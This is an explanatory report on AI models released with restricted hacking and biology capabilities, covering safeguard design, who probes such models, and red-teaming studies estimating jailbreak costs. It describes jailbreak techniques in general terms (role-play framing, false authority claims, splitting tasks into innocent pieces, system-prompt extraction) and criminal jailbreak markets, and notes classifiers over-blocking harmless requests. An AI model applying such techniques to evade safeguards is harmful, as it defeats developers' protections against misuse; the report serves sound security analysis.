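# How attackers probe AI models released with restricted capabilities, and what would prove a bypass

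## What a restricted launch blocks and what remains in the model

In a restricted launch, a developer releases an AI model to the public but blocks, withholds or reduces the abilities it wants to keep from general users. The practice applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. It spread among the leading developers in 2026, once their strongest models could find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them. In 2026, the restricted capability has mostly been hacking, followed by advanced biology.

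A model family is a group of related models from one developer. Some members differ in size or training, while others share the same trained network and differ only in their safeguards. If the public version shares its network with an unrestricted one, it still contains the restricted capability. Residual capability is the capability that remains in a released model behind its safeguards, and it is the most an attacker can gain by bypassing them.

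Claude Fable 5 is a clear example of a restricted launch. Anthropic, an AI company, released it to the public on 9 June 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which is why they have different names. Anthropic says in the same announcement that Mythos 5 has the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. By Anthropic's account, then, the underlying model available to the public has those capabilities too.

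### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. For years afterwards, developers preferred to release their models with added safeguards rather than hold them back. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to offer it to the public. It gave access to about 50 companies and organisations that build or maintain critical software, most prominently through Project Glasswing, an effort to patch flaws before attackers got models this capable.

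Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports a test that supports the worry. On the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a successful exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) less than 1% of the time, while Mythos Preview did so 72% of the time. These rates don't measure success against real Firefox users, because the test covered only one of the browser's several layers of defence and the successes relied heavily on two bugs that are no longer in Firefox. The increase between the two models is still very large.

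Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before releasing Mythos-level models widely. By June, the preview had gone to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), and the public version was ready. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

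The underlying skill did not shrink in those months. Anthropic told its partners to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The public therefore received a network at least roughly as good at hacking as the one that Anthropic had judged too dangerous in April, and the whole case for releasing it rests on the safeguards. (Anthropic did put people on the problem. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch.)

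A developer can restrict who may use a model, what it will answer, or what it has learned. Each kind of restriction leaves an attacker something different to look for.

### Who may use the model

An approved-user programme, such as Glasswing, keeps the restricted capability available, but only to people the developer has vetted. Approval may lift only some of the restrictions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also planned a programme that would give biologists the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards off but its cyber safeguards still on.

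OpenAI takes a similar approach. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model to reach the level it labels "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines that level in part as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding the steps. Anyone can use Astra, but OpenAI first gave full access to its cyber capabilities to a small set of "alpha testers", including the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name, Fortune (2026) reported. Wider access for defenders was to follow through Daybreak Blue, one of two tiers, Blue and Red, in OpenAI's security programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* described those tiers in August, when OpenAI also offered approved users a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

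Vetting can distinguish between users who send identical requests, which a filter on requests cannot do. A professional tester with a client's permission to break into its network may type the same requests as a criminal attacking that network. The difference lies in who they are and what the client has authorised, and only a check on the person can establish that.

When access is limited to vetted organisations, attackers can still look for a way onto the list. A stolen login, a false identity or a dishonest employee at an approved organisation would each give them the full capability without clever prompting, and the growth from 50 organisations to 150 presumably created more such openings. The vetting also does nothing to the public model. If that model shares its network with the restricted one, keeping the capability from the public depends on which requests the public model refuses.

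### What the model will answer

The oldest way to control answers is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. The model keeps the skill but learns a tendency not to use it on request. The strength of that tendency varies a lot between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results from a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, which test prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. That is a real improvement, but Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. These percentages depend on which attacks OpenAI chose for the set, so they don't measure a real attacker's odds of success.

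OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company can also make Astra refuse a broader range of dual-use requests, meaning requests that could serve defence or attack, for accounts it flags as potentially high risk. The same prompt can therefore get different responses depending on the account. Even for ordinary accounts, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports, the standard release refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a flaw.

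Because trained refusals sometimes fail, developers add safety classifiers. These are separate, usually smaller AI systems that screen the conversation and step in when a request or an answer appears dangerous. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's outputs to give it Fable's abilities. When a classifier fires, the request falls back to a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. That model answers instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice saying so.

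Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback, and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest. It also ran Fable 5 on a series of hacking evaluations, in which the classifiers kept the model from making any progress. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those runs, so the results show that the classifiers detect undisguised hacking, but not that they would stop an attacker who disguises it.

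Because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is itself capable, a useful answer to a security question may have come from Opus and prove nothing about Fable. The fallback notice keeps honest users informed, but it also shows a prober roughly where the boundary is. Fable 5 also had at least one different kind of restriction. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model gave degraded answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI. Degradation is harder to study from outside than a block, because a deliberately worse answer can look like a genuine failure.

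As a slower check in addition to its classifiers, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days and analyses it for patterns of misuse, including attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI also has offline detection. Neither company expects any one safeguard to be enough by itself, and Anthropic says that preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible. It says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

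These restrictions do not remove the capability from the model. To use it, an attacker has to find a form of request that the classifiers do not block and the model does not refuse, and then keep getting answers for long enough to be useful.

### The four categories of cyber request and the safety margin

A classifier needs a definition of "dangerous", which is hard to write for cybersecurity because much of defenders' work is the same as attackers'. After the summer relaunch of Fable 5, Anthropic published the scheme its cyber classifiers follow, which sorts requests into four categories.

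| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, smuggling stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
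| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block here is probably an error |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the prohibited category, such as evading detection software. It justifies the ban by arguing that these techniques help attackers far more than defenders. The high-risk category covers work that is routine for professionals and legitimate when authorised, but the classifier cannot verify authorisation. For now, Anthropic blocks this work on Fable 5 and directs the professionals to Mythos, so its system for restricting answers depends on its system for granting access.

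When the task is finding flaws, the line between the two dual-use categories depends on whether other widely available models could have found the same flaw. The line therefore moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. A search that counts as high-risk in June could count as low-risk by December, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

Suppose the owner of an online shop pastes in the shop's code and asks Fable 5 to look for security flaws. She has no special approval, so she is using the public model, and a classifier screens her request. A request for help with a flaw she already knew about would be benign. But the wording of a request to search for flaws doesn't determine its category, because nobody can tell in advance whether the search will find an everyday mistake that any current model would spot or a flaw that only a top expert would see.

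The classifier blocks requests past a cut-off on a scale from plainly harmless to plainly harmful. Because classifiers make mistakes near the edge of the harmful region, Anthropic sets the cut-off further towards the harmless end. The requests between the cut-off and that edge, known as the safety margin, are probably fine but get blocked anyway. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more requests from honest users. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and said it knew this would frustrate people.

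The shop owner's request may well fall in that band. If it does, Opus 4.8 does the search instead, she sees the notice, and she probably still gets a decent list of bugs. If the classifier allows the request, Fable 5 reads the code, and the safeguards stay active because the classifiers respond to harmful output as well as harmful requests.

If she now asks for a program that uses one of the flaws to break in, she is asking for exploit development. That is high-risk dual use, so the request is meant to be blocked even though the shop is hers. A Glasswing partner could make the same request to Mythos 5, whose cyber safeguards Anthropic has lifted. If she then asked for ransomware to deploy through the flaw, her request would fall in the prohibited category, which is supposed to be blocked whatever explanation she gives.

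Because of this margin, someone who reports a jailbreak after getting a probably harmless request past the classifier has bypassed the classifier, but may not have obtained anything the developer was seriously trying to withhold.

### What the model has learned

The remaining option is to make the skill weak or absent in the network itself. A developer can leave the relevant material out of the training data, or can train the finished model further to make it worse at the task, which researchers call unlearning. If this works, little or no capability remains for a clever prompt to draw out, and an attacker would have to put the skill back. They could retrain the model, which requires a copy of the network or a service that lets customers train it, or they could supply the missing knowledge in the request and hope the model is generally intelligent enough to use it.

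A skill can be suppressed without being removed. A model that fails every hacking test may lack the ability, or may still have it in a form that a different prompt or a small amount of retraining would bring back, and ordinary use does not show which is the case.

The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI list for Fable 5 and Astra all leave the skill in the network. Anthropic names classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. OpenAI names trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection with disruption of threats. Anthropic wanted to serve the full capability to approved users and the restricted version to everyone else from one underlying model, so it could hardly have trained the hacking skill out of Fable without also training it out of Mythos.

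Developers also have a commercial reason to leave offensive capabilities in the model. Much of what a model needs to know to exploit a bug, it also needs to know to find and fix one, and customers pay for the fixing. The Decoder quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying, shortly before the Glasswing announcement, that an AI that is good at finding vulnerabilities for defence "can easily be repurposed for offensive purposes". Developers may have no way to remove only the offensive capabilities, and a less precise removal would presumably make the model less valuable as a programmer.

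OpenAI has done roughly the reverse by training a separate model for security research to find and validate exploitable flaws. It introduced this model on 5 November 2026 and offers it through Daybreak. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as a major leap in capability. The public Astra presumably lacks whatever the extra training added, and no jailbreak would recover it. It is doubtful that this gives much protection, because Astra had reached the Critical level two months earlier without that training. OpenAI's published hacking scores for Astra, including a perfect result on a benchmark of writing exploits for known flaws, come from the model with Daybreak Blue access. That access has fewer safeguards, so the scores are a fair guide to the capability that remains in the ordinary release.

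### How the restrictions move after launch

A restriction in the network is fixed until the next round of training. A classifier is much easier to replace. Within two months of launching Fable 5, Anthropic replaced two of the model's classifiers, making the cyber classifier stricter and the other looser. Anthropic had suspended the model in June, after a reported bypass led the US government to impose export controls. When it restored access on 1 July, the new cyber classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one had.

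At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and harmful biology is hard to separate from harmless biology. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Using a crude, very broad classifier let Anthropic release the model weeks or months sooner than a precise one would have, but it also blocked people with ordinary questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the over-blocking as a running joke and mentions users whose sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

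On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the classifier. The company rewrote its "constitution", the set of rules that separates blocked from permitted content, to describe harmless uses in detail. It took comments from internal and external experts, then retrained the classifier on new data built from the revised rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in the company's own testing. After the change, questions about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology mostly got through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, which by then led to a newer model, Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development.

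The 85% is the reduction in interruptions, which users had complained about. It does not measure how many harmful requests the narrower classifier misses. Anthropic says only that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, which may be adequate. Because of the change, test results from Fable 5 also need a date. A biology question that was blocked in July but allowed in late August is not evidence of a jailbreak, and a trick that worked on the cyber classifier in early June may have stopped working by July.

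The releases current in December 2026 again share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November. Fable 5.2 has the cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI published the release's safety document, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reproduces the card's main findings, including stronger protections against distillation and an admission that resistance to jailbreaks got worse during development. OpenAI responded by adjusting the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz reads as only a partial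 fix. The 91.5% refusal rate from September is for the earlier Astra, and there is no good reason to assume it holds for GPT-6.2 Astra.

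## Who probes a newly released model, and what they want

Six kinds of people probe a restricted model in the first days and weeks after its release. Some want to use it to attack someone, while others want to copy it, sell access to it, or become known for breaking it.

| Who | What they want | What they can spend | What they do with a working jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Money, and help with any stage of an attack | Varies a lot; often other people's accounts | Hide it, or sell it |
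| State-linked operators | Intelligence, access to foreign networks, propaganda | Months of work and many accounts | Hide it |
| Sellers of jailbreaks and model access | Paying customers | Little, since the goods only have to look convincing | Advertise the result, hide the method |
| Rival laboratories | Answers and reasoning to train their own models on | Company budgets and huge numbers of queries | Hide it |
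| Public jailbreakers | Reputation | Mostly spare time and a subscription | Publish it quickly |
| Paid or invited researchers | A fee, a bounty or a publishable finding | Working hours, sometimes with special access | Tell the developer, and perhaps publish later |

The groups overlap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of case studies from September, describes an extortionist who also claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. The extortionist would have looked like a researcher to whoever handled those reports.

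### Criminals and state-linked operators

Criminals mostly want a model to speed up work they already do, and they don't depend on any particular one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted in February that threat actors may use different models at different points in an operation. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, describes a criminal setup that Google's analysts found on an exposed server. Its software, exploit_agent, was connected to several leading commercial models and some that run locally. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw the patch fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it. Google said it had not previously seen threat actors automate this work with no human in the loop.

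Those flaws already had patches, which makes the job easier than finding unknown ones. But an operator with that kind of setup can treat a new release as one more component to try. If Fable 5 blocks a request, another model may answer it. The operator has reason to put real effort into getting the restricted capability only if it is clearly better than what the other models offer.

Some criminals do make the effort. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking, financially motivated actor whose stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. The actor tried more than a dozen ways to get it, and every attempt failed. A campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It is hard to say what criminals like this can afford, because many of them run their attacks on stolen keys billed to someone else.

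State-linked operators can usually be patient. The May issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. A group linked to China pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a relay, so a ban on one account presumably did little to disrupt its work.

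State-linked work can involve a small staff. Anthropic investigated an espionage operation whose Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. They used Claude models below the Mythos class, so they already had considerable capability without a restricted model.

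Much of what states want from models isn't restricted. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian propaganda operation that hid behind fake journalists and a think tank. A hacking classifier isn't designed to flag requests for newspaper articles.

When state-linked hackers want help with an attack, they tend to pose as people with a good reason to ask. The February issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the Chinese group APT31 posed as a security researcher trying out a tool when it asked Gemini to analyse test results against specific targets in the United States. Another Chinese group used Gemini several days a week, but the model refused its attempts to build things that broke Google's rules. In an assessment that predates Fable 5, Google's analysts wrote in May that threat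 actors had not yet made any breakthrough in bypassing the core security logic of leading models.

### Anthropic's review of 832 banned accounts

Case studies favour dramatic incidents, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture of people who misuse a model for hacking. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the user seemed to pose, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm.

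Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

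Technical skill was a poor guide to who was dangerous. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users drew on about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled on about 20. The state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100, yet its 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in the software its operators had built around the model, which let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input. Guru and colleagues conclude that the highest-risk actors "are not always the loudest or the most prolific". "Loudest" here refers to activity on the platform rather than public boasting, but the finding suggests that a developer watching for the busiest abusers would miss some of the most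 dangerous ones.

The review has some serious limits as evidence about attackers in general:

- The 832 are a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned in that year. The team picked those with enough detail to map, and anyone Anthropic never caught is missing altogether. Careful attackers are presumably over-represented among the missing.
- Better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge.
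- An account isn't a person. Given the pooling that Google describes, 832 accounts could belong to considerably fewer groups.
- The risk score expresses how worrying a case is, and doesn't predict whether an attack would work.

Guru and colleagues also counted attack techniques rather than jailbreaks, so someone who got malware out of Claude may have tricked it or asked for innocent-looking pieces of code and assembled them elsewhere. The study period ended in March, so none of this misuse involved Fable 5. The 832 accounts give a fair idea of who was likely to try to misuse Fable 5 when it launched, but they can't show whether any of those people got past its safeguards.

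### What the sellers are selling

Someone who can't jailbreak a model can try to buy a jailbreak, or access to a model that supposedly doesn't need one. Buyers who don't get what they paid for have little recourse, because the goods are illicit and the seller is usually anonymous.

Xanthorox's sellers advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for writing malware, ransomware and phishing messages, meaning an independent model running on machines they controlled. Google Threat Intelligence Group found no custom model. Xanthorox's makers had jailbroken several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini, and connected them to open-source tools. Google then disabled the accounts it could link to Xanthorox.

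The sellers had an obvious reason to lie. Google's analysts say threat actors struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature commercial ones. Customers who believed the advertisement would also have been wrong about their privacy, because at least some of their requests went to Google.

Xanthorox's customers were using commercial models without knowing it, but other sellers falsely claim to provide a commercial model. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude. The group sent its customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole their Anthropic logins.

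The name on a criminal product is weak evidence of which model it uses. A product advertised as an unlocked Fable 5 could be an older Claude model or a rival's model with weaker safeguards, or it might not exist at all. Customer satisfaction is also weak evidence, because a buyer who only wanted a phishing page would get a decent one from either model. A criminal can therefore be mistaken, without lying, about which model helped with an attack.

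### Why the loudest claims come from people unlikely to attack anyone

A jailbreak loses value to an attacker once it is public, because the developer can then ban the accounts that use it or replace a classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. An attacker with a working method therefore has good reason to use it sparingly and keep it secret.

Public jailbreakers, by contrast, want attention. They are hobbyists and independent researchers who break models and post the results, such as the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, who was among those claiming to have bypassed Fable 5. Being first matters a lot, which encourages people to announce a result before they have checked how much of the blocked capability they got. A screenshot of an unusual-looking answer can attract attention even if the answer wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack.

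Paid and invited researchers say less in public. A developer that hires people to attack its model wants to hear about weaknesses before anyone else does, so it normally asks them to report privately and wait for a fix. (Google thanks outside researchers for this kind of help with Gemini.) Their findings tend to reach the public late, in the developer's summary, or not at all, so some of the best-informed people contribute very little to the public argument in the first week.

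Rival laboratories have no reason to speak up either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from early July 2026, tried to extract the private reasoning that its models produce before answering. One comparable campaign against Gemini used more than 100,000 prompts. Copying of this kind was also the only misuse of a Fable or Mythos-class model among the cases in Anthropic's September report. A rival mainly needs a large supply of good answers, most of which can be about harmless subjects, so it may have to evade the safeguards against distillation but not those against hacking.

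Public claims of a bypass therefore over-represent the people who gain from being noticed, and a large number of claims in launch week reflects the model's fame more than the danger. Such claims can still be true, and the true ones may do harm. When a hobbyist publishes a working method, any criminal who reads the post can use it, at least until the developer closes the gap.

### Criminal forums around the Fable 5 launch

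Security companies with accounts on forums criminals use can see some of what they say to each other. The *Flash Report* from the threat-intelligence company ZeroFox collects what its researchers had seen by 16 June 2026, a week after Fable 5 launched. They found some questions, some offers for other models, and one claim to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions.

A user of the forum Exploit asked whether anyone had tested a jailbreak on the models yet, and said that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram. This shows that the user was interested in jailbreaking the models but didn't have a tested method.

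ZeroFox found Telegram offers of jailbreaks for older Claude models, but none for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. On 8 June, the day before the launch, one seller claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the latest versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, but gave no prices. A claim that broad should probably make a buyer more suspicious. Because Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 at launch, someone with a working Opus jailbreak could have got a striking answer in a Fable session and credited it to Fable.

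The one specific claim came on 10 June, a day after the launch. A Russian-speaking user, d4rm3an, said on the forum ReHub that they had extracted and bypassed Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. According to d4rm3an, weaknesses in those instructions made it possible to write prompts that got around the restrictions on security topics. The post included a demonstration, the full jailbreak file and an explanation.

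This is more than most boasts offer, and it suggests that criminals don't always hide what they have. Forum users also have reputations to build, and a free sample can advertise later sales. But extracting a system prompt does not by itself recover a restricted capability, because reading or defeating the model's instructions does not switch off Fable 5's separate classifiers. Getting around the security restrictions would matter more, but ZeroFox reports no test of that claim. "Security topics" could cover anything from an explanation of a well-known flaw, which other models give freely, to a working exploit for an unknown one.

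ZeroFox warns that it cannot always independently verify the information it relies on. It also sells monitoring of these forums, so it has a commercial interest in treating the chatter as important. ZeroFox calls it "almost certain" that threat actors will keep looking for weaknesses in these models, which is very likely true even if d4rm3an's claims were made up.

The lack of Fable 5 offers on Telegram is equally weak evidence that the safeguards held. Sellers had little time to develop a product or find customers, because on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic announced the government directive that led it to suspend the model. After the suspension, a jailbreak would have been hard to sell because nobody could use the model.

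## How the search for a working jailbreak proceeds

Nobody can work out in advance which prompt will get past a model's safeguards, so attackers find jailbreaks mostly by trial and error. For each attempt, they pay for the query, spend time reading the answer, and risk losing the account. It therefore makes sense to start with whatever worked on the developer's earlier models, find out roughly where the new one begins to refuse, and then vary and combine known ideas. Attackers keep the few prompts that work and use them repeatedly.

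Criminals don't publish records of their failures, so it is hard to say how long their searches for a jailbreak take. The best figures come from researchers who ran the same kind of search and counted their attempts.

### Old jailbreaks on a new model

Old jailbreaks take the least effort to try because somebody else has already invented them. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model as soon as it comes out. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before the testing was finished, so 11 is a minimum.

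A drop that large probably reflects a real improvement, but the 11 are hard to interpret. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, the requests 0DIN used, or its test for success. Some of the 11 may also have been successes against the fallback model, Opus 4.8. (0DIN also sells a scanner for running tests like these.)

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the June launch, a partner that tested Fable 5 for Anthropic sent single-message requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, with or without any of 30 old, public jailbreak techniques. Both this result and 0DIN's could be right, since 0DIN and the partner probably used different requests and jailbreaks.

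Once a jailbreak is public, the developer can add its wording and close variations to a classifier's training data. The published text then stops working, but the weakness behind it may remain. For example, a model might discuss something in a story that it would refuse to discuss if asked directly. A classifier that recognises one popular story blocks that story, but the model may still be laxer about fiction in general, and anyone who understands this can write another.

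In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They expected developers to have patched the exact text of well-known jailbreaks, so they took ideas from papers, code repositories and online forums and, in most cases, wrote their own versions.

Adapting a method to a new version of the safeguards can take substantial work. Trajectory Labs, one of the companies that tested the safeguards before launch, developed a method on an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

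Anthropic reported on 30 June that its new cyber classifier blocked the technique behind the suspension in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to the specific technique in the report Anthropic received, and a reworded attack based on the same idea might succeed more often. Anthropic tries to anticipate rewording by training its cyber classifiers partly on attacks that its own automated systems generate.

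### Where refusals begin

An attacker who knows roughly where refusals start can avoid requests that are certain to fail. Fable 5's fallback notices and Anthropic's published categories give a rough idea of where that is, but the real boundary is less regular. ALICE, another company that tested the safeguards, found that they blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently, although it couldn't get the model to complete any of the tasks Anthropic had set. An attacker can therefore expect some early successes near the boundary, though most will probably be on harmless requests within the safety margin.

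The boundary also depends on what has already happened in the conversation. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past the classifiers and failed. It found that the classifiers detected both individual risky keywords and the broader pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together. Someone who splits a task into innocent-looking pieces may therefore get the first few but not the rest.

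In Fable 5, a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. The attacker sees only the final decision and presumably can't tell which stage caused a block, so they learn less from each failed attempt.

### FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations

Attackers often combine several techniques in one prompt. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for doing this:

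- 23 ways of presenting the harmful request itself, such as role-play or a document for the model to complete
- 21 additions that support the request, such as a false claim of authority
- 17 ways of changing the form of the text or turning it into another medium
- 6 fixed follow-up messages to send after the model's first answer

These blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, far too many to run. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) built another 500 by hand. Each combination used at most one change of form, because stacking several tends to produce prompts that the model itself can't read.

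The team tested these combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were detailed technical requests reviewed by outside experts, and the rest were more general but plainly harmful. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If a combination worked on at least half, the team tried it on 24 new ones, and only combinations that again worked on at least half went on to the full 72. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed that it complied, was relevant, and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist.

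A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for a model if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Anthropic uses the term for a jailbreak that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, including long ones in which the model uses tools, so counts under the two definitions aren't comparable.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
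|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

Expertise raised the share of combinations that worked from about 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from about 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two weaker models. It didn't help on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On the weaker models, the expert red-teamer mainly stuck to a few techniques that help and left out those that do nothing or make things worse. The expert doesn't seem to have found new kinds of weakness, since the expert's success rates across the ten pairings of these models with the five domains closely followed those of random search (a rank correlation of 0.93).

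Newer models don't always resist jailbreaks better than the ones they replace. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, had none, so the test can't measure how much Fable 5 improved on Opus 4.8.

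### What the cost estimates measure

The dollar estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and tries the combinations in random order. The attacker tests each combination on eight requests, discards it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on about a hundred requests before relying on them. The estimated cost is the price of one attempt times the average number of attempts per combination times the number of combinations tried before one works. Timm and colleagues then raise the estimate if the successful combinations are close copies of one another, since ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas.

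On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 combinations succeeded, so an attacker would expect to try about 16 before finding a universal jailbreak. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 succeeded, so the attacker would expect to try about 56. Without the quick first check, the estimated cost for cyber on Gemini would rise from $581 to about $6,200.

For an attacker who wants help with hacking, the estimated cost is $206 for Grok and $581 for Gemini. The Gemini estimate is about twice the model's headline figure, presumably because the headline figure counts a success in any domain. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for either model.

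*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold between models. The top figure, $14,200, applies to every model and domain where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. With zero successes the formula would give an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues put in about three instead. A search that would produce three successes on average still has about a 5% chance of producing none. The $14,200 figure therefore depends on how long they searched and isn't an estimate of the true cost of breaking Fable 5, which could be $15,000 or several million.

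The $14,200 figure assumes random search, so a more skilled attacker might pay less. It also leaves out wages, the cost of building the tools, and any accounts the attacker loses.

### What zero in 1,000 allows

If a share p of all possible combinations would pass FAR.AI's test on Fable 5, the chance that 1,000 random draws contain none of them is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. If one combination in 100 worked, that chance would be about 0.004%, so the search rules out a share that high. If one in 1,000 worked, the search would still find none 37% of the time.

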